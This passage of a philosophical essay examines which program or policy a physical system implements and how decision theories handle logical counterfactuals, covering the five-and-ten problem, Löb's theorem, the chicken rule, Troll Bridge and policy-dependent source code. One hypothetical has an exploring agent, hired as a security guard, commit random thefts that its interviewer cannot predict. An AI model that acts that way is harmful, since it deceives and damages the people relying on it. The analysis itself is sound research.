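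Chalmers replies that the rock matches only a trace, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to move to a state labelled B if it were in one labelled A, however it got there. The rock fails, because slightly different weather might have sent it into a state with no label. If the automaton's table also includes a move from C to D that never happens on this run, the object would have to make that move too if it were in C. A stone on a shelf matches the trace of "red today" over three green days, since neither presses anything. It does not implement "red today", because red light would not make it press.

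*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues that over a finite period every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Bishop and Chalmers disagree about whether unused responses could matter to a mind. Such responses do matter to a policy, since a policy consists mostly of responses outside the trace.

Chalmers found that his condition alone still allows simple objects to implement many automata. Any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it implements every automaton that takes no inputs. Inputs make this harder, because the same state must lead to different results for different inputs. Yet an object with a dial and a complete record of its inputs still implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. For example, an automaton might test whether each number it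 receives is prime and then output zero regardless. A device that always outputs zero, with a dial and a record of its inputs, implements this automaton without doing any arithmetic.

Chalmers therefore requires the parts of an automaton's state to match separate parts of the object. Some contrived systems still qualify, but they would have to grow enormously. With only three parts, such a system would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

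These difficulties concern which program an object runs. They don't affect its policy, because all the automata that Chalmers's device implements respond to inputs in the same way. Once we specify what counts as an input and an output, a machine can have one definite policy even if there is no single answer to how it computes that policy.

### What counts as a press

But people have to decide what counts as an input and an output. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means "negative" on both, the foreign calculator does the sum and then flips the answer's sign. If the sign's meaning is reversed in that country, both calculators do the same sums. MacAskill sees no deeper fact about whether they run the same algorithm.

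MacAskill is criticising functional decision theory, under which an agent should take account of every place where its algorithm is running, including inside a predictor. If it is a matter of interpretation whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, the theory makes no definite recommendation. MacAskill also warns that on most accounts of implementation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to suppose that the economy changed along with its decision. One reply is that a good account of implementation should exclude such matches, and that we need such an account anyway if we think whether a creature is suffering depends on what its brain computes.

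Shagrir also discusses systems that implement several automata at once. For example, a lamp machine might keep its arm up on green days, lower it halfway on the first red day, and lower it all the way on later red days. If halfway counts as a press, its policy is "red today". If only all the way down counts, its policy is to press on every red day except the first. The machine has both policies, and whether it "would have pressed" at GR depends on which one we mean, but its arm would undoubtedly have gone halfway down. As Chalmers says of automata, people can choose which description to use, but whether that description is accurate is an objective matter.

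MacAskill's objection therefore weakens claims that two systems run the same algorithm more than it weakens claims about what one machine would have done. "The arm would have gone down" describes a physical event, so rewriting the manual doesn't change whether it is true.

Tests can also cover only part of an implementation. Taylor considers an agent that checks a computer's records to find out whether it follows a certain program. She points out that some of the computer's possible states may be unreachable, so the agent cannot falsify a claim about what the computer would do from them. Suppose the lamp machine has a spare bit that no sequence of colours ever sets to 1. If that state is part of the program, Chalmers's definition requires the machine to respond correctly from it, but showing the machine different colours could never reveal a mistake. The policy again avoids the program's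 problem, because it has no rows for states that no history leads to. It does have a row for GR, a history the machine never received but could have, if someone had given it a red lamp on day two.

### Whether the explanation is circular

Chalmers's answer to Putnam makes it hard to explain counterfactuals by appeal to policies. Suppose we say that the machine would have pressed at GR because it implements "red today". Part of the reason it counts as implementing "red today" and not "never" is that it would have pressed at GR. The policy cannot make the counterfactual true if the counterfactual is part of what gives the machine that policy.

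Putnam had raised a related complaint, that counterfactuals depend on a vague idea of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that implementation does not need counterfactuals of that kind. The machine must press in all, or perhaps most, situations in which it is in the right internal state and receives a red light, not just in the one most like the actual situation. The connection between red light and pressing must therefore be lawful, in the way that gravity is.

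This avoids the circularity because the explanation now starts outside the policy. The laws and the machine's wiring make the connection lawful, the lawful connection makes the machine an implementation of "red today", and an observer can then read its response to a red lamp from the table. But the laws and the wiring now explain that response, and the policy is a convenient intermediate step, as it was when physics determined everything.

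Chalmers leaves open whether to exclude extraordinary circumstances from "all situations". If we include them, a surge that burns out the motor may show that the machine never implemented "red today". If we exclude them, we have to say which circumstances are extraordinary, and that brings back the problem of choosing which states to consider.

Explaining counterfactuals by laws would still be circular if laws depended on counterfactuals. Many philosophers distinguish a law from a coincidence by saying that a law would have held in other circumstances. Lewis's account avoids the circle because it defines laws through simplicity, strength and actual events, without explicitly appealing to what would have happened. Taking governing laws as basic also avoids it. A Molinist avoids it by taking the counterfactuals as basic, but a policy is then only a list of them and doesn't explain any of them.

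Lewis's account has a different problem in counterfactual mugging if physics leaves your response to tails open. Suppose that nothing else in history indicates what you would have done on tails, and that it is a law that Omega pays exactly those people who would have paid on tails. If Omega sends the $10,000 after heads, the best summary of history will include the rule that you pay on tails, and if it sends nothing, the summary will include the rule that you refuse. Either decision would turn out to be correct, so Omega has no fact to consult before making it. Adams raised the same problem for Molina's God, whose knowledge of what people would do also came too late to guide a decision. Omega would not have this problem with a lamp machine, because it could inspect the wiring before deciding whether to pay.

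## What would have happened had the agent acted differently

Omega's payment depends on a response counterfactual, but people who make or judge decisions often need an action counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An agent that picks the best of several options seems to need an action counterfactual for every option it rejects.

### A robot that knows its own program

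Jessica Taylor imagines a robot that learns that its program is A and then has to choose between two actions, X and Y. It believes it could take either, and it takes X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed before it chose, including that its program is A, and A returns X. The robot still wants to believe that it could have taken Y, and to know what would have happened if it had.

A's output on a given input is as fixed as the result of a sum. A returns X on the robot's input, so if the robot had taken Y by running A normally, A would have returned Y on that same input. A small miracle or a slightly different past could have made the robot's arm move differently, but neither could change the result of a calculation. "If A had returned Y" therefore introduces a logical counterfactual, and anyone can prove its "if" clause false by running the program.

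The robot could try to avoid the problem by supposing that A returned X as usual and something else moved its arm. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, explain why they find this inadequate. In their example, two identical deterministic agents, who know they are identical but cannot communicate, play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. The table gives one agent's payoff.

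| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent imagines changing only its own action, and thinks its copy will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so it defects. Its copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1. If the agent instead imagines that their shared algorithm returned "cooperate", both cooperate and each gets 2.

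Functional decision theory uses the second supposition. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that the theory assumes every implementation of the agent's decision function would give the same output. Many decision theorists still think it rational to defect against a copy. Anyone who prefers the second answer has to explain what would follow if a fixed algorithm returned a different output from the one it does return.

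### When the "if" clause is impossible

A counterfactual whose "if" clause could not have been true is called a counterpossible. On the standard theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, every counterpossible is true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends this result with an argument that needs few assumptions:

1. The truth of a counterfactual depends only on the possible worlds where its "if" clause holds, and on whether its "then" clause holds in them.
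2. If the "if" clause is impossible, there are no such worlds. Nothing is left to distinguish one counterpossible from another, so they are either all true or all false.
3. "If A had returned Y, A would have returned Y" merely repeats itself, so it must be true. Therefore they are all true.

It is then true that the robot would have become rich if A had returned Y, and also true that it would have been destroyed, so neither statement helps the robot compare Y with X.

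Ordinary speakers judge some counterpossibles true and others false. For example, it is impossible to square the circle, which means constructing a square of the same area with only a ruler and compass. Yet it is natural to say that if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had secretly done so, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and to deny that they would have. Williamson holds that both conditionals are true, and that we reject one because we rely on a rule of thumb that sometimes misleads us. He adds that a counterpossible can still be informative. If someone who wonders whether Plato was Socrates hears from a person he trusts that 2 + 2 would have been 5 had they been identical, he can infer that they were different people. But the robot already knows that A does not return Y, so it would learn nothing from such a conditional.

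Nolan, Brogaard and Salerno, and Kment have explored the main alternative, which adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. In the impossible worlds most like ours where Hobbes squares the circle, the children presumably pay no attention. This result fits ordinary judgements, but the approach requires a way to tell which impossible worlds are most like ours.

It is hard to say what would have happened if a deterministic program had returned a different output. Soares and Fallenstein point out that we can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, which means, roughly, that computers could quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. This description would still seem right if someone proved that P does not equal NP. Yet in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so no consequence is better supported than any other. They ask which laws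 of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something else, and how that failure would affect other algorithms, but they are not sure these questions are meaningful.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent might try to use ordinary logic instead of counterfactuals. It would look for proofs of statements such as "I take this action → I get this much money", which are false only if the first part is true and the second is false. This can fail, as in the five-and-ten problem.

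An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about how much money it gets. *Embedded Agency* describes a version in which the agent and its world are both programs, and each has access to the other's code. The world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "I take the 5 → I get x, and I take the 10 → I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

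If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. This follows from a theorem that Löb published in 1955 about formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If P is a contradiction, "if P is provable, then P is true" means that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

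For the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "I take the 5 → I get 5, and I take the 10 → I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof, and 5 is more than 0, so it takes the $5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half begins with something false. An arrow statement that begins with something false is true.
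4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out this whole argument, because it has the code of both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The agent proved "I take the 10 → I get 0", which is true because the agent never takes the $10. "I take the 10 → I get 10" is true for the same reason. *Embedded Agency* calls the agent's proof spurious. More time to think does not help, because a longer search makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

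The agent's design makes this easier because it treats $10 as the default. A different agent could look at the shortest proofs first and take whichever action they support. It would quickly prove the obvious facts about both notes and take the $10. But if someone made the world's program harder to follow without changing the amounts it pays, the shortest proof could be spurious.

Löb's theorem can also be helpful. *Math for AI safety* describes programs that read each other's code and provably cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they are not copies. One way to build them is to make each program cooperate if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, both programs find proofs and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, so they do cooperate. Each program only has to work out what the other will do, which the other's code determines.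 The five-and-ten agent also has to evaluate an action it won't take.

A reader commenting on the forum post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the problem to using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if". This seems right, since nobody who had decided to leave a $10 note on the table would conclude that it was worthless. But it doesn't explain what the counterfactual "if" means for a fixed program. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't define it either, because conditioning on an action the agent is certain not to take means dividing zero by zero.

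An outside observer can make the same mistake about a program that does no reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "low", although "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Their procedure for finding the best action starts from the best outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it. Because the observer knows the whole program, the observer can prove that it never returns "medium", and therefore can also prove "it returns medium → it earns 3". If the procedure checks "medium" before "high", it wrongly picks "medium" as the best action.

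Spurious proofs do no harm if the procedure is evaluating its own choice. Suppose the system could prove that the procedure will not choose some action. It could then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the search would stop at that outcome. Returning this action would contradict the first proof, so the procedure would have to return another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Since it actually takes that other action, it gets the best outcome. If there is no action that the system can prove the procedure will reject, the proofs that the procedure finds are genuine.

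### Acting against one's own proofs

Spurious proofs depend on the agent being able to prove what it will not do. A real agent may never be certain of this, because its hardware can fail, but *Embedded Agency* explains why a little uncertainty does not solve the problem. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path, and thinks it would take the right path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. A damaged robot would probably do other foolish things, so the robot expects the right path to end badly, regardless of where it leads, and keeps left.

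A more direct remedy is the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will not take an action, it immediately takes that action. It behaves like the contrarian lamp machine, but defies its own proofs instead of an observer's messages. If its formal system is consistent, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make the proof's conclusion false. In a version for agents that use probabilities, the agent takes any action it has assigned probability zero.

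Another remedy is exploration: the agent occasionally takes each action at random and learns from the results. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Even then, it may learn the wrong lesson. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer will not hire an agent with a policy of stealing, but may not be able to predict a theft caused by random exploration, or may overlook it as a one-off. The agent's experience of random thefts would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

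### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule can also cause the kind of circular proof that it is supposed to prevent. In an example that *Troll Bridge* credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, an agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it doesn't cross. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

The first version uses an agent that searches for proofs about each action and takes the one with the highest provable payoff. Here the dumb reason is that the agent's formal system is inconsistent. Let Q be "I cross → I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

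1. Suppose Q is provable, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. It crosses only if it has also proved that crossing gives 10 or 0. By following the agent's code, the system can prove that it crosses. So the system has proved that the agent gets −10 and that it gets something else, which means the system is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

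The agent also proves that staying gives 0, so it stays. Its decision is defensible, because crossing is safe only if its system is consistent, and it cannot prove that. But its certainty that the bridge would have exploded seems wrong, because if the system is consistent, the troll had no reason to blow up the bridge.

In a second version, the agent weighs probabilities and follows the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. An almost identical proof makes the agent certain that crossing would end in an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing still raised it by 10. Here the decision itself looks like a mistake, because the agent could reasonably have judged the risk small.

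In a third version, which addresses exploration, the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent that learns from both experience and proofs may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again. An agent that learns only by trial and error is less likely to stop for this reason. If it starts out expecting good results, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

One reader thought the first agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent. The post's author agreed that this was the argument but objected to it by comparing the agent to a chess player. A player should work out where a move leads without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she may reject a good move as mad when it looks mad only because she would reject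 it. This seems a fair requirement for a counterfactual about an action, and the agent's proof does not meet it.

The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs, which arise in much more ordinary situations than Troll Bridge. But designers who use it must either accept that their agents fail on Troll Bridge or find another account of what an unchosen action would have led to.

### Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals

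Taylor thinks there will never be a good account of logical counterfactuals, because reasoning about an incoherent situation eventually reaches a contradiction. She offers two ways to do without them.

The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that the robot takes certain actions and makes certain observations, and there is no further fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. Before it acts, the robot does not know what it will do, so arrow statements about both X and Y can be informative, and it can choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows that it took X, every arrow statement that begins with Y is trivially true.

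On this view, an action is open only relative to what someone has not yet worked out. For an observer whose faster computer has already run A, Y was never open. Taylor considers it a serious drawback that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decision. A reader replied that the agent who knows more is more right. That is true of predictions, but someone who knows exactly what A returns no longer has any informative arrow statements about Y, so she cannot use them to criticise the robot for choosing X. Taylor also accepts that a nonrealist probably needs the chicken rule and so has to deal with Troll Bridge.

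Abram Demski thinks nonrealists should not rely on arrow statements. He prefers conditional probabilities, which he treats as basic rather than defining them as ratios of other probabilities. An agent could then have a definite expectation about an action it gives probability zero. Demski claims such an agent could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. An agent could also escape Troll Bridge by believing in basic counterfactual facts that a proof of Q does not settle, but then it would no longer be a nonrealist.

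Taylor's second alternative, which she has come to prefer, is policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different. A deterministic program computes only one policy, so the robot would also have had a different program, B, and would have seen B when it looked at its code. The robot's mistake was to imagine taking Y after seeing A. On this view, we can suppose without contradiction that the robot took Y. But what the robot sees at one time now depends on its whole policy, including what it would do later, and standard models of an agent acting step by step do not allow that.

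Taylor's view also blocks spurious proofs without needing the chicken rule. Such a proof relies on A returning X. An agent that accepts the view would hold that if it took Y, its program would not be A, so the proof would not stop it from considering Y.

The view doesn't determine which program B is. Suppose the lamp machine that runs "never" had pressed on day two, after two green lamps. Its program might have been "always press" or "press only on day two", which lead to different actions on day three. One reader of Taylor's proposal suggested a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of the idea, but warns that a troll could punish an agent for acting on such a special exception, treating it as a dumb reason. She also concedes that the choice of program is not fixed in general, although it may not matter in most decision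 problems.

### An agent that copies a lucky self

One of Demski's objections to policy-dependent source code is that it only moves the contradiction further back. If the robot's program had been B, that would conflict with the process by which programmers wrote A. Taylor replies that this process and whatever led to it would also have been different. The differences would eventually trace back to something that could have been otherwise, such as the initial state of the universe or a random event. This is much like Dorr's account of a red lamp, in which the whole past differs slightly.

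Demski's main worry is that the past might have to differ a great deal for the agent to have acted differently. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path, which pays 10, and a right path, which pays 5. After many of these choices, any sensible program goes left. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine a world where its program goes right despite everything it has observed. Such a world might be very unlike ours, and its right path might pay 100.

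Demski describes how this could go wrong repeatedly:

1. For each number N, imagine an exceptional version of the agent. It normally goes left, but it goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on at most 1/N of them.
2. Suppose that the worlds containing these exceptional agents have very varied payoffs, and one in ten is far better than the real world.
3. By about N = 10, there is likely to be an exceptional agent in one of the very good worlds.
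4. Once the real agent has gone left more than 90 per cent of the time, that exceptional agent would go right. If the real agent also goes right, it may turn out to be the lucky one. If it goes left, it learns that it is not.
5. So it goes right until it is back under the threshold, and later does the same again.

The agent would lose 5 on about one turn in ten forever, because it imitates an imagined agent in a better world. Demski admits that this outcome is far from certain, since Taylor has not specified a full decision procedure.

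Taylor answers that logical counterfactuals give stranger results. If a program that always chooses the best path had gone right, then going right would have been best, even though the reward is half as large. It is more reasonable to conclude that an agent that goes right has a different goal or does not always choose the best path. Unusual choices would also be evidence about how the agent came to exist, since an odd goal probably has a different origin from a simple one. Demski found the approach more plausible after this exchange but still thought it would fail in his example. His objection seems strong. He grants that the imagined worlds are consistent, but asks why an agent should choose between two paths by considering what happens in worlds very unlike its own.

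Taylor also asks how much the agent is supposed to know. If it ignores what it has computed about programs, it has no good reason to trust its beliefs about which program leads to which behaviour. He wants the agent to use all its logical knowledge and set aside only what it has observed.

Taylor expects her approach to have much in common with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that the agent takes it. Meulemans and colleagues develop a theory of this kind in which the agent is part of the universes it considers. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it treats an action it is considering as evidence about which universe it is in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, the agent expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates. It does not have to suppose that a fixed computation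 returned a different output.

This also works for agents that are similar but not exact copies. The theory gives simpler universes more weight, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if its initial hypotheses include the true universe. But the proof only covers predictions of what the agent will see given the actions it actually takes, so the agent could still be wrong about an action it never takes.

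### Removing facts about the agent

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong suggests forgetting some of what we know about an agent before asking what would have happened had it acted differently. If we know everything about the agent and its world, only one action is consistent with our knowledge, so we have no alternative to compare it with. If we forget certain facts about the agent, several complete and consistent possibilities remain.

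In the five-and-ten problem, we could forget everything about the agent except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its average payoff is then 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero. This requires no exploration, and we never suppose that a program returned something it does not return. If we had kept the belief that the agent maximises its payoff, only taking the $10 would have remained possible.

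We sometimes have to forget observations as well. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees that the large box is full, which already implies that the agent will leave the small one. To compare the two choices, we forget both what the agent will choose and what it sees. Agents that take only the large box then get $1 million, and agents that take both get $1,000.

Leong considers a harder case in which the choice of boxes leads to another offer. Agents that take one box can then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while agents that take both can choose between nothing and $10 million. If we forget too much about how an agent decides, we can't say what taking one box is worth, because different agents would choose differently in the second offer. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all three choices.

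A critic commenting on Leong's post objected that there are so many ways to forget that the proposal hardly reduces the problem. Choosing which facts to remove seems to need the same judgement as constructing a counterfactual directly. The critic also pointed out that a person studying the problem from outside can choose what to forget, but the agent inside it has to manage without that help. Leong replied that the proposal was preliminary, and that caring about consistent situations should be easier to justify than caring about inconsistent ones. That is an advantage, but until there is a rule for what to forget, two people can remove different facts and reach different answers.

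The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* proposes such a rule for functional decision theory. It represents facts, including the outputs of programs, as points in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To suppose an action, we cut the arrows leading into it, forget everything downstream of it, and then set the action to the chosen value. The forgetting makes no difference with physical causes, because the action's effects are still in the future when the agent chooses, but it can matter with logical causes. For example, the hitchhiker's arrival in town is downstream of whether his program pays, so he has to forget that he has arrived, and then he sees a reason to pay.

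We need to know which logical facts depend on which others. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests working this out from the agent's uncertainty before it knew the facts, because when one fact causes another, the probabilities show a characteristic pattern. This requires some way of returning the agent to that earlier state. Another suggestion is to measure how much the arguments for two facts have in common. The post's own procedure still relies on intuition to draw the diagram.

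### Why the program does not settle the answer

A decision problem seems easy to solve from the outside. *Embedded Agency* explains that we usually describe the problem first, leaving a gap for the agent, and then try different agents in the gap. Most of the difficulty is in dividing the world into an agent and everything else, which our description has already done, but an agent inside the world isn't given that division.

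Even from outside, we may be able to make the division in more than one way. Suppose a second lamp machine in the next room runs the same program, "never", and also sees three green lamps. The caretaker comes only if both machines ring their bells on the same day. Would he have come if the first machine had pressed its button on day two?

| What we suppose | Second machine on day two | Caretaker |
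|---|---|---|
| Someone pushed the first machine's button | no press | does not come |
| The makers gave only the first machine a program that presses at GG | no press | does not come |
| The makers gave both machines a program that presses at GG | press | comes |
| The program "never" returned "press" at GG | press, if all copies must agree | comes |

An observer who has the code of both machines and the building's wiring plan can work out each of the first three rows. For the last row, she also has to assume that nothing else follows from the contradiction. The code doesn't determine which row she should use. But she can find out what the first machine would have done at a red lamp on day two by looking up GR, where the entry is "no", without knowing anything about the caretaker or the other machine.

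Her purpose sometimes determines which row applies. An engineer testing the bell circuit would push one button and leave the other machine alone, so she needs the first row. A manufacturer choosing one program for every machine of this design needs the third.
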